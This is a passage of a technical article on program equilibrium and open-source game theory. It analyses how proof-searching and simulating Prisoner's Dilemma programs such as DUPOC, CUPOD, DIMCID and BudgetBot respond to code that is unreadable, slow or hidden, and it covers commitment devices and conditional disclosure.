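5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

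Step 2 takes some care, because a statement about a program has to refer to the program's code by a number, and an ordinary number doesn't change when you swap the action symbols. Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct a name for each program that becomes the name of its mirror image when the symbols are swapped.

Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this one holds for every $k$, however small. It has also been verified in Lean, software that checks each step of a formal proof, so an error in the derivation is unlikely. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs.

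The result depends on the proof system, and Duclaux and colleagues claim it only for theirs. If a system fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging the symbols could turn a valid proof into an invalid one, and step 1 would fail. The two programs must also have the same limit to be mirror images. A CUPOD with a much larger limit might prove that DUPOC's search fails, and would then defect too.

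Both kinds of error occur in this match, a false alarm by DUPOC and a miss by CUPOD. CUPOD's cooperation is hard for DUPOC to verify because CUPOD cooperates only when its search finds nothing, so DUPOC would have to prove that the search fails.

With large and equal limits in this proof system, the payoffs are:

| | Other submits DUPOC | Other submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Player submits DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
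| **Player submits CUPOD** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player who can choose only between these two programs gets 3 more by submitting DUPOC, whatever the other player submits. The four pairs of payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the choice that is always better for the individual also leads to mutual cooperation when both players make it.

### Triggers that test a conditional

DUPOC tries to prove that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues consider two programs that instead test how the opponent's action depends on their own. *CIMCIC* cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. *DIMCID* defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

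CIMCIC works much as its designers hoped. It is unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Two CIMCICs with large limits cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. A short proof that both cooperate would also prove the conditional each is looking for, and so would make both cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that they do cooperate. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason.

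DIMCID was meant to forestall exploitation by defecting first. The paper poses its match against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked "easy", and answers that both programs cooperate, which is false for large limits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID then defects against every other program, even CooperateBot, which never defects.

The mistake comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is therefore true whenever DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. Let $p$ be the statement that DIMCID defects against some opponent, and $q$ the statement that this opponent defects against DIMCID.

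1. DIMCID searches for a proof of $\neg p \to q$, which is equivalent to "$p$ or $q$".
2. Any proof of $p$ becomes a proof of "$p$ or $q$" with a few more characters.
3. When DIMCID finds such a proof, it defects, which makes $p$ true. So a short enough proof of $p$ implies $p$.
4. By the bounded theorem, $p$ has a proof when the limit is large, and DIMCID defects.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour, $q$. DIMCID punishes its opponent based on a statement that is true only because DIMCID itself defects. Against CooperateBot, this gives DIMCID 3 and CooperateBot −1, whereas the 2022 answer would have given each 2.

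Critch and colleagues proved that two DIMCIDs defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD. Both results are special cases of the new theorem, which shows that DIMCID always defects once its limit is large enough. The theorem also settles DUPOC against DIMCID, which they had left open. Since DIMCID defects, DUPOC cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, so DUPOC defects too. The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC is still unknown because it depends on proof lengths that nobody has been able to determine.

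CIMCIC uses the same kind of conditional but avoids DIMCID's mistake. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its conditional true, but CIMCIC would respond by cooperating, which would make the proof wrong. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. With DIMCID, the corresponding proof causes DIMCID to defect, so the proof's conclusion is true.

DIMCID was presumably meant to defect against opponents that would exploit a cooperator. Identifying them requires knowing what an opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated, even when DIMCID is going to defect. The formal conditional does not capture this.

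### Advice for institutions that become transparent

Critch and colleagues apply the contrast between CUPOD and DUPOC to human institutions. They imagine two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. The two then sign a joint statement predicting, from the inspection records, that both will cooperate. If each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, both can accept the prediction and act on it. The statement is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. It is circular, much like the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that a simpler proof of Löb's theorem would match it more closely.

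Other institutions may cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well enough to predict a defection. If they become transparent, each may learn enough to predict that the other will defect, and the prediction may be self-fulfilling, as it is for two CUPODs. The paper therefore suggests that an institution consider moving from a CUPOD-like policy to a DUPOC-like one before it reveals its inner workings.

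How good this advice is depends partly on how much the institutions can work out about each other. The theorems for two DUPOCs and two CUPODs hold above a threshold, and Duclaux and colleagues note that such proofs show a threshold exists but don't compute it. Below it the advice is wrong, because two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. An institution that adopts a DUPOC-like policy before its partners are transparent cannot yet verify that they will cooperate, so it would defect against partners it has been cooperating with. It would do better to announce a policy that takes effect when both sides become transparent.

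It also matters whether both institutions follow the advice. If only one does, and the result for DUPOC against CUPOD carries over, the institution that changes its policy exploits the other. The advice is still good for the institution that follows it, but the other may see the change as the provocation.

DUPOC is safe because a proof of cooperation cannot be wrong, but a real inspector can be mistaken or deceived, and an institution with a DUPOC-like policy would then cooperate with a defector. The argument from Löb's theorem also needs reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources needed to produce them. Critch and colleagues say their theorems should not be expected to describe agents without these abilities, though they think highly general reasoners may have them. Barasz and colleagues were more cautious and did not consider it straightforward to apply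 such results to governments or corporations.

Programs can still cooperate under some uncertainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When the proof-search limits are large and $q$ is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, which is 80% when $q$ is 0.9. They cite this result to suggest that institutions with imperfect knowledge of each other might also make self-fulfilling predictions. But each program still reads the other's exact code, even though both act at random, so the result does not cover an institution that is unsure which policy the other one has.

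Duclaux and colleagues study that kind of uncertainty by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. Their version of DUPOC adds up the probabilities of the programs that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because even if every proof is correct, the actual opponent may be a program that the proofs do not cover.

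They also prove that if both players can always change their program's action without changing what the other side observes, reading code doesn't change the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player picks a program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. An institution is in this position if it can publish one set of rules and act on another. A DUPOC-like policy then doesn't help, because nobody can tell from the published rules what the institution will do.

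## Code that cannot be analysed within the time allowed

DUPOC defects whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it can fail only because the search limit is too short. A program that runs its opponent under a time limit has the same problem when the run doesn't finish in time. It still has to act, so its programmer must decide in advance whether a failed analysis counts as provocation.

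### What a failed analysis reveals

Sometimes no proof fits within the limit, even though running the opponent would reveal its action. The failure to find a proof is then evidence about the method of analysis, not the opponent's intentions. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. But a step-by-step record of a long run can be far longer than the short argument DUPOC searches for.

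In other cases neither a proof nor a simulation finishes in time. This is weak evidence of bad intent, because honest programs can be slow. DUPOC, for example, searches for proofs alphabetically, which Critch and colleagues note takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Running DUPOC for one second would probably reveal nothing about its decision, even if it was going to cooperate.

An author may also have made the code obscure on purpose. Whether that is suspicious depends on what the author stood to gain. If the reader cooperates with code it can't analyse, obscurity helps a defector, so it is a reason for suspicion. If the reader defects against such code, a defector gains nothing from obscurity, and the author more likely had something else to protect or didn't know who would be reading. Either way, a program can't distinguish deliberate obscurity from complexity that wasn't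 meant to hide anything if its only information is that its time ran out.

### BudgetBot: willing to cooperate but out of time

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a small example of a well-meaning program that fails to recognise a cooperator. It is called BudgetBot:

```
run opponent(my_code) for up to one second
if it returns an action:
    return that action
else:
    defect
```

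BudgetBot copies any cooperative reply that arrives in time. The post's test, which edits the opponent's code and then analyses it, correctly finds that BudgetBot would not exploit a cooperator, so the testing program cooperates. In the real game, however, BudgetBot has to run the testing program, including its editing and analysis. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 3, while the testing program gets −1.

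The ε-grounded FairBot can also exceed the time limit. Suppose 20 nested runs of it fit in one second. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain outlasts the limit with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{20}$, which is about 12% when ε is 0.1 and 82% when ε is 0.01. A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes a false alarm more likely when the opponent is short of time.

Two BudgetBots always defect against each other, a needless conflict between identical copies. Each runs the other, which runs the first, and so on until a timer expires. The outermost timer started first, so it expires first, and both programs defect.

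If BudgetBot cooperated on a timeout instead, two copies would cooperate with each other. But a defector could then stall by counting to a large number before defecting. As long as the game itself allowed more than a second, this version of BudgetBot would time out and cooperate.

A commenter under the post suggested replacing the clock with an allowance of computing steps, called "gas". A program that runs another gives it part of its own gas, so the innermost simulation runs out first and the programs above it have steps left to use its answer. If programs cooperate when their gas runs out, two copies cooperate. But a program can detect from its remaining gas whether it is in a simulation, so a defector could cooperate whenever it had less than the full allowance and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues' scheme avoids this because a simulated program cannot determine how many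 rounds come after its own.

### WaitFairBot: more time does not help

FairBot has no limit on the length of its proofs, yet Barasz and colleagues describe a family of cooperative programs that it can never recognise. The construction uses the fact that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, unless it is in fact inconsistent. One can add its consistency as a new axiom and call the result PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add that as well to get PA+2, and so on. The program *WaitFairBot$_K$* cooperates if two conditions hold:

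- PA+$K$ is consistent.
- PA+$K$ proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot$_K$.

If these systems are sound, as this kind of work assumes, the first condition is true and only the second affects what WaitFairBot$_K$ does. It cooperates with CooperateBot and never with a defector. But proving that it cooperates also requires proving the first condition, which Peano arithmetic cannot do. FairBot therefore finds no proof that WaitFairBot$_K$ cooperates, and defects. Since FairBot defects, PA+$K$ cannot prove that it cooperates, so WaitFairBot$_K$ defects too. This mutual defection is needless, since both programs would have cooperated with CooperateBot.

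If FairBot searched for proofs in PA+($K$+1), which includes the consistency of PA+$K$, the argument from Löb's theorem would work and the two programs would cooperate. But FairBot would still fail against a WaitFairBot with a larger $K$. Barasz and colleagues claim that every program fails against some WaitFairBot if it defects against DefectBot and its action depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, but they only sketch the proof.

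The first condition is also redundant, because it is always met. Without it, WaitFairBot$_K$ would be an ordinary FairBot with stronger axioms, and the original FairBot would cooperate with it. So its programmer could end the conflict by deleting that condition.

### CupodTrollBot: proving that a search failed

WaitFairBot is an artificial case, but a similar problem arises whenever a program cooperates because a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate it with *CupodTrollBot*, which defects against CUPOD and cooperates with everyone else:

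```
if some proof of at most k characters shows
   that the opponent's code is CUPOD's:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Against DUPOC, CupodTrollBot's search fails because DUPOC's code is not CUPOD's, so CupodTrollBot cooperates for every value of $k$. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but it would need a proof of at most $k$ characters that another search of up to $k$ characters finds nothing.

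Such proofs are not always available. Suppose that whenever a search of up to $k$ characters fails, some proof of at most $k$ characters shows what the searching program then does. A contrary program could search for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one within $k$ characters and defect otherwise.

1. If the program found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. A sound system rules this out.
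2. So the search fails and the program defects.
3. By the supposition, some proof of at most $k$ characters shows that it defects.
4. That is the proof the program was searching for, so the search would have succeeded, which contradicts step 2.

Some failed searches therefore have no proof of failure within the same limit. Nobody knows whether CupodTrollBot's search is one of them. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that a search fails also shows that the system contains no short contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. If DUPOC's search succeeds for some large $k$, then the system can prove in about $k$ symbols that no proof of about $k$ symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof of this exists for every $k$, because only finitely many cases need checking, and its length must be at least some fixed positive power of $k$. Whether about $k$ symbols are enough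 is an open question.

If DUPOC finds a short enough proof, it and CupodTrollBot both cooperate. Otherwise DUPOC defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, and the payoffs are 3 and −1. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes for all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. Nine of the outcomes, all involving DUPOC or CIMCIC, depend on whether short enough proofs exist. If none exist, the strict program exploits a cooperator in all nine.

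The problem predates proof limits. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is FairBot, the second proof has to show that FairBot's proof search fails. Peano arithmetic cannot show this, so PrudentBot uses PA+1 for that step. A program with a proof limit does not have this remedy and, according to Duclaux and colleagues, can only move to a larger budget.

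CupodTrollBot's behaviour is easy to establish in other ways. Running it means searching all strings of up to $k$ characters, which DUPOC has already done in its own failed search, so simulating it would roughly double DUPOC's running time. Its author could also rewrite it to compare the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does. It would act as before, and DUPOC with a large limit should find a short proof that it cooperates. More generally, code is easier to verify if cooperation follows from a search that succeeds, because a proof can then include what the search found.

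### When to cooperate with an unreadable program

When every opponent either matches the program's action or always defects, cooperating pays if the share $q$ that match it exceeds one third. Some of the programs it cannot read may instead cooperate unconditionally. If these make up a share $a$ and the defectors a share $d$, the program's average payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q + 2a - d \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3a$$

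Since the shares add up to 1, cooperating is better by

$$2q - a - d = 3q - 1$$

So the threshold stays at one third, however the rest divide between unconditional cooperators and defectors. The division doesn't matter because cooperating with either kind costs 1 and changes nothing about what the opponent does. If cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, the threshold is $c/b$. An author who learns that most unreadable programs are harmless has therefore not yet learned whether to cooperate with them. What matters for the payoff is how many of them would stop cooperating in response to a defection. (An author who minds exploiting harmless programs would set a lower threshold.)

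The relevant $q$ is the share of unreadable programs that cooperate exactly when they meet cooperation, which can be far lower than the share among all programs. Suppose that 80% of all programs behave this way, and that 5% of them are unreadable, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 4% of all programs are unreadable and behave this way, while 8% are unreadable and do not. So $q$ is one third, and a program does equally well by cooperating or defecting.

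It also depends on how readable the choosing program is. An opponent can match an action only if it can predict that action, and it is hard to prove that a program will cooperate when the cooperation follows from a failed analysis. CUPOD cooperates when its analysis fails, and DUPOC defects against it. The opponents that count towards $q$ are mainly those that run the program or have a much larger proof limit.

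### What authors gain by writing clear code

So far the calculation has treated the unreadable programs as given, but authors can choose how readable to make their code. The table shows what an author earns against CUPOD, which is lenient towards unreadable code, and against DUPOC, which is strict. A program is "clear" if the opponent can prove within its limit what the program will do, and "obscure" if the opponent can't.

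| Program submitted | Payoff against CUPOD | Payoff against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear, cooperates** | 2 | 2 |
| **Clear, defects** | 0 | 0 |
| **Obscure, cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Obscure, defects** | 3 | 0 |

The best choice against CUPOD is to defect and hide the defection in unreadable code. Leniency can work only while few authors exploit it this way. As more do, defectors make up a larger share of the unreadable programs and $q$ falls, until cooperating with those programs gives a worse result than defecting.

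The best choice against DUPOC is to cooperate in a way it can verify. But an author whose program is too complex to verify gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The strict default therefore penalises cooperative programs for being complex and gives their authors a reason to defect.

Critch and colleagues regard DUPOC's strictness as an advantage. They argue that it rewards legible cooperation and does not reward "spaghetti code", meaning code too tangled to analyse efficiently. DUPOC also cooperates with other programs that reward legible cooperation, which gives programmers a reason to adopt the same policy. They suggest that DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on any population that contains them, but leave open the question of when such a population would come to consist only of programs that reward legible cooperation.

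Legibility depends on the reader as well as the code, which is a difficulty for this argument. A DUPOC with a limit of a billion characters may be able to analyse a program that one with a limit of a thousand cannot, and an author who doesn't know the limit can't tell how much to simplify. A shared standard would help. Critch and colleagues note that if two DUPOCs begin their searches with the known proof that they cooperate, both finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They also expect that faster verification would leave authors less freedom in how they write their programs.

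An author could go further and attach a proof that the program cooperates. Checking a proof is far quicker than searching all possible strings for one. The author, who is probably best placed to know why the program cooperates, would then do most of the work that its complexity creates.

### Proof and simulation are compatible

DUPOC's strictness does not require its opponents to search for proofs as well. The compatibility result that Oesterheld proved in 2022 covers DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, and any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The case of DUPOC against the ε-grounded FairBot shows how:

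1. If there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, because its code says so.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the FairBot. It either cooperates without looking or copies DUPOC's action.
3. So a proof that the FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this means that there is such a proof.
4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and the FairBot does the same.

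The simulation causes no regress here, because DUPOC searches for proofs about the FairBot and never runs it. The argument for CIMCIC is shorter and doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the conditional that CIMCIC tries to prove follows directly from the FairBot's code.

PrudentBot must be adjusted because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a threshold probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, a threshold of 90% works, but at 95% PrudentBot defects and the FairBot cooperates only one time in ten.

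Proof-based programs that are written differently can also be logically equivalent. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares FairBot's definition with one by Slepnev and another by James Payor, and finds that all three are equivalent.

So programs that use different methods can avoid conflict, but they may still conflict if one has less time than the other. Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length. The ε-grounded FairBot usually has to run DUPOC's whole search to cooperate with it, and BudgetBot would have to do the same within one second.

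### Softer responses and their costs

A program could respond to a failed analysis by searching further before it defects. This quickly becomes impractical with the alphabetical search. If the proof language uses 50 different characters, allowing proofs to be ten characters longer multiplies the number of strings to check by about $10^{17}$. Searches guided by heuristics, such as those in existing proof software, do much better, but even with a fast search, searching longer achieves nothing against WaitFairBot. A DUPOC whose limit is far above CupodTrollBot's can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, but two programs cannot both have the larger limit.

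If searching lowers a player's payoff even slightly, two DUPOCs are no longer an equilibrium, because either player could submit CooperateBot, still get 2 and avoid that loss. The other player would then do best to defect without searching.

Another response is to run the opponent when no proof turns up:

```
if some proof of at most k characters shows
   that the opponent cooperates with this program:
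    cooperate
else:
    return opponent(my_code)
```

This program still cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC when the limits are large, because the argument from Löb's theorem needs only the first branch. It also cooperates with CupodTrollBot, however the open question about proof lengths is resolved. If the opponent is deterministic and the simulation finishes, the program cannot be exploited. But when two such programs both fail to find a proof, each simulates the other forever. A small chance of cooperating without looking at the opponent would stop the regress but make the program slightly exploitable. A time limit would also stop it, but the program would then need a default for timeouts and would have BudgetBot's problem.

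If the program can neither prove what another program will do nor simulate it, it can cooperate with probability $p$. A defector with such obscure code then earns $3p$ on average, which is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating clearly if $p$ is below two thirds. An obscure cooperator earns $3p - 1$ on average, which is positive if $p$ is above one third. Between these two values, a cooperator with complex code still gains something, and a defector earns less by hiding its defection than it would by cooperating openly. At $p = 1/2$, the obscure cooperator gets 0.5 and the obscure defector 1.5, while the program itself loses 0.5 on average to each obscure defector.

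But an author whose code has to stay obscure still gets 1 more by defecting, because $p$ is the same whatever the obscure program does. Leniency also weakens the incentive to write clearly. When $p$ is zero, an author can gain up to 2 by submitting clear code that cooperates instead of an obscure defector, before counting the effort of making the code clear. When $p$ is one half, that gain is only 0.5.

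## Refusal to reveal code

An author can hide a program's code to prevent an opponent from analysing it. The opponent's program then receives a blank in place of the code, and its author has to decide in advance how it responds. It also matters whether the hidden program can read its opponent's code. A *sealed program* neither shows its own code nor reads its opponent's, while a *one-way reader* hides its own code but reads its opponent's.

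### Sealed programs

A sealed program has no information about its opponent, so its action cannot depend on what the opponent does. The usual argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma then applies, even if the sealed program is certain to cooperate. Defecting against it is the best move whether or not anyone suspects the program's author of anything, so it is not a punishment.

Authors who expect this have a reason not to seal their programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) makes the choice part of the game. Each player picks a commitment device, which reads the other player's device and then selects an action. A player can also decline to commit by picking a *neutral* device, which is a sealed program. It plays one fixed action against everyone, and no opposing device can tell which action that is.

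Their example is a divorce settlement with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. A spouse can also go without a lawyer and privately decide to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used here, one spouse gets:

| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, defects |
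|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **No lawyer, defects** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The flexible lawyer never does worse than the alternatives and does better against another flexible lawyer, so both spouses hiring one is an equilibrium. But the flexible lawyer also defects against a spouse who has no lawyer and cooperates, a false alarm that leaves that spouse with −1. The lawyer could avoid this only by cooperating with unrepresented defectors too, and has no incentive to, since defecting against the cooperator gets the client 3 and cooperating would get 2.

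Kalai and colleagues prove that voluntary devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. In their construction, each player submits a plan for both players, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a pair of actions from the plan. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other's number is random. If the plans differ, or if a player declines to commit, each player plays its fallback.

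Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. A plan that draws lots for who gives way earns each player 5 on average. If the fallback is to fight, a player who declines to commit gets at most 2. A player who proposes a different plan faces the same fallback, even if that plan is just as fair. Like CliqueBot, the device responds to any departure from the agreed plan, not only to a refusal to commit.

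### Programs that read but stay hidden

A one-way reader's opponent receives a blank instead of the reader's code, so the reader can learn what the opponent will do by running the opponent's code on a blank. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because the opponent doesn't have the reader's code to run in return. The reader can then base its action on the opponent's, like a player who moves second after seeing the first move.

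A program that hides its own code but reads its opponent's could copy the action it finds there. If more than a third of these one-way readers did so, cooperating with a blank would give a higher payoff than defecting, by the calculation for unreadable programs. But an author who cares only about the payoff has no reason to write a copier. An opponent that cooperates with blanks can't distinguish a hidden copier from a hidden defector, so it cooperates with both, and the defector gets 3 while the copier gets 2.

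This is a case of the theorem by Duclaux and colleagues about players who can change their program's action without changing what the other side observes. A player has *undetectable deviations*, in their terms, if such a change is possible for every program the player might submit and every observation the program might receive. The proof is short:

1. Take an equilibrium in which neither player chooses a program at random, and suppose that player 1 has undetectable deviations.
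2. If player 1's action were not the best reply to player 2's action, player 1 could switch to a program that takes the best reply and looks the same to player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same input as before and take the same action.
4. Player 1 would gain, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

If player 1 hides its code, player 2 cannot detect when player 1 deviates. Player 1's equilibrium action must therefore be a best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect. Player 2 then does best to defect too, so cooperation is lost in equilibrium even if only one side hides its code.

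The theorem applies to authors who choose the program that is best for themselves. It does not rule out hidden programs that would have reciprocated cooperation. An author might have submitted one out of concern for the other player, or because they had only one version to submit. Whether hiding code is evidence of hostility depends on why someone with a cooperative program would hide it.

### Why silence can give a defector away

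The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that silence is a bad sign. Suppose that sellers have goods worth 10, 20 or 30, in equal numbers, and can prove their value for free. If nobody does, buyers pay the average, 20. The sellers whose goods are worth 30 then prove it and charge 30. Buyers now know that the remaining goods are worth 10 or 20 and pay only 15, so the sellers whose goods are worth 20 prove it as well. Only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, so buyers are right to assume the worst about anyone who does. Economists call this *unravelling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, summarise the later literature as showing that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they know behave as if they had revealed it all.

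Suppose a program defects against blanks and can analyse any code it receives. A one-way reader that would return the program's cooperation gets 0 if its author hides its code and 2 if its author reveals it, so the author reveals it. A defector gets 0 either way. Only defectors then stay hidden, so defecting against blanks raises no false alarms.

This depends on the program defecting against blanks. If it cooperates with them, a willing cooperator already gets 2 and gains nothing by showing its code. The market is different because sellers of the best goods could always get a higher price by standing out from the average, while a program that already receives full cooperation cannot receive more.

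Showing code may also lower a program's payoff by some amount $c$, since its author might have to document the code or might lose a trade secret. Against a program that defects when it sees no code, a willing cooperator gets $2 - c$ by showing its code and 0 by hiding it, so it hides its code when $c$ exceeds 2. Treating this refusal as hostile is a false alarm that leads to needless conflict.

How often this happens depends partly on the trigger. Suppose that 80% of programs return whatever action they find, that the other 20% defect, and that all of them can read other programs' code whether or not they show their own. Suppose also that showing their code would lower the payoff of one in ten of the first group by more than 2, and the payoff of the rest of that group by only a small amount.

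- If their opponents defect against blanks, the silent programs are the 8% with high costs and the 20% that defect. About 29% of the silent programs are willing cooperators, which is below one third, so defecting against them pays.
- If their opponents cooperate with blanks, nobody pays to show code. Then 80% of the silent programs are willing cooperators, so cooperating with them pays.

Whether programs defect against blanks (programs that don't reveal their code) or cooperate with them, the policy produces evidence that supports it. Defecting against blanks is worthwhile unless more than one in eight of the willing cooperators have high costs. Cooperating with blanks, like leniency towards unreadable code, lasts only until enough authors exploit it by submitting defectors that hide their code.

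Unravelling can also fail when the reader doesn't know whether the other side is able to show its code. A contract might forbid it, so silence is weaker evidence even if showing the code had no other downside.

### Code that reveals a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, in which a player could prove something favorable about itself but still refuses to reveal its code. Two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a division of it, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they go to war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. It can make a sneak attack on either place, but it would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it would gain by choosing the right one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, for example, a guess loses 0.5 on average, so country 1 does not attack.

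If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely to have a strong army, but it does have one, they go to war. Country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also find country 2's weak point, which country 1 would then attack. Country 2 may therefore do better to refuse inspection. The refusal would be a poor sign of hostility, since country 2 would gladly prove its strength if it could do so without revealing its weak point.

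Source code can also contain a weak point, such as a password or the lowest price its owner would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who would rather not reveal everything because the other side, once informed, would take the whole surplus from the deal. In some equilibria, these senders do worse than if they could not prove anything. The option to disclose can therefore hurt a player who has a harmless reason not to use it.

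### Disclosure on condition

Country 2 would have less to fear if it could admit inspectors only on condition that country 1 did not misuse what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton design commitment devices that can set such conditions. The game goes as follows:

1. Each player learns its own private information.
2. All players submit their devices at the same time. A device has a *revelation function*, which decides whether to reveal the player's information to each of the others, and a *response function*, which picks the player's action.
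3. Each revelation function reads the other devices and makes its decision. A device can withhold information but cannot reveal anything false.
4. Each response function picks an action based on the other devices, the information they have revealed to it, and a shared random signal.

In equilibrium, the revelation functions check that everyone has submitted the agreed devices. If so, all players reveal their information and take the agreed actions. If one player has submitted something else, the others reveal their information only to each other and take the actions that minimize that player's payoff. They withhold their information because the deviator could use it to limit the damage. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast this with earlier devices by Peters and Szentes, which reveal information unconditionally and so leave the punishing player exploitable.

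Each decision to reveal depends on which devices the others submitted, not on those devices' decisions, so the procedure is not circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that it can sustain every feasible outcome that is at least as good for each player as the punishment, including all the efficient ones. In the example, country 2's device could admit inspectors only if country 1's device ruled out the sneak attack and offered a division that reflected the army's strength.

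A device may keep information private, such as its password or its owner's lowest price, but the other players can always read the rule by which it decides. A player who also hides the rule has not submitted the agreed device and faces the punishment. A player whose device is written differently but would make the same decisions is also punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulation-based programs are meant to avoid punishing such equivalent devices.

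If conditional disclosure is available, fear of misuse no longer explains a refusal to reveal code. The refusal is then stronger evidence of hostility, although disclosure still has other drawbacks that could explain it.

### A similarity score in place of code

Kalai and colleagues left open what players could achieve with partly observable devices. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each player learn only a single number about its opponent, which measures how differently the two players' programs make the present decision. A mediator could supply this number, so neither player would have to show its code to the other.

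In the main example, each player submits only a threshold, $\theta$. The player's program cooperates if the reported difference is at most $\theta$ and otherwise defects. The reported difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

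It is an equilibrium for both players to submit a threshold of 1, and then both always cooperate. Suppose that player 1 lowers its threshold slightly, to $1 - \delta$:

- The distance between the thresholds is now $\delta$.
- Player 1 cooperates if $\delta$ plus the error is at most $1 - \delta$, which has probability $1 - 2\delta$.
- Player 2 cooperates if $\delta$ plus the error is at most 1, which has probability $1 - \delta$.

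Player 1 gains $2\delta$ by cooperating less often but loses $3\delta$ because player 2 also cooperates less often, for a net loss of $\delta$. Defecting more would make player 1 less similar to its opponent.

The error also creates false alarms. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, but if both players submit 1/2, each program cooperates with its exact copy only half the time, and the players average 1 each instead of 2. How often players can cooperate in equilibrium also depends on how the error is distributed. If it is normally distributed and cooperating gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up, then in every equilibrium the players cooperate at most half the time.

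Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, even a score of 0 or 1 can in principle sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. The measure in their proof returns 0 when both players submit the prescribed programs and 1 otherwise. This is CliqueBot's test, except that the programs receive only the result. If the score is always the same, however, only the equilibria of the original game remain.

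Policies do not easily learn to use such a score. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with two random policies and trained each in turn to do its best against the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. But policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues measure how much information a program needs about its opponent before cooperation can last. Each program receives a probability distribution over a library of eight programs instead of its opponent's code, with more weight on those that resemble the real opponent. A library program at distance $d$ from the real opponent has weight proportional to $e^{-d/T}$, so a smaller $T$ reveals more about the opponent.

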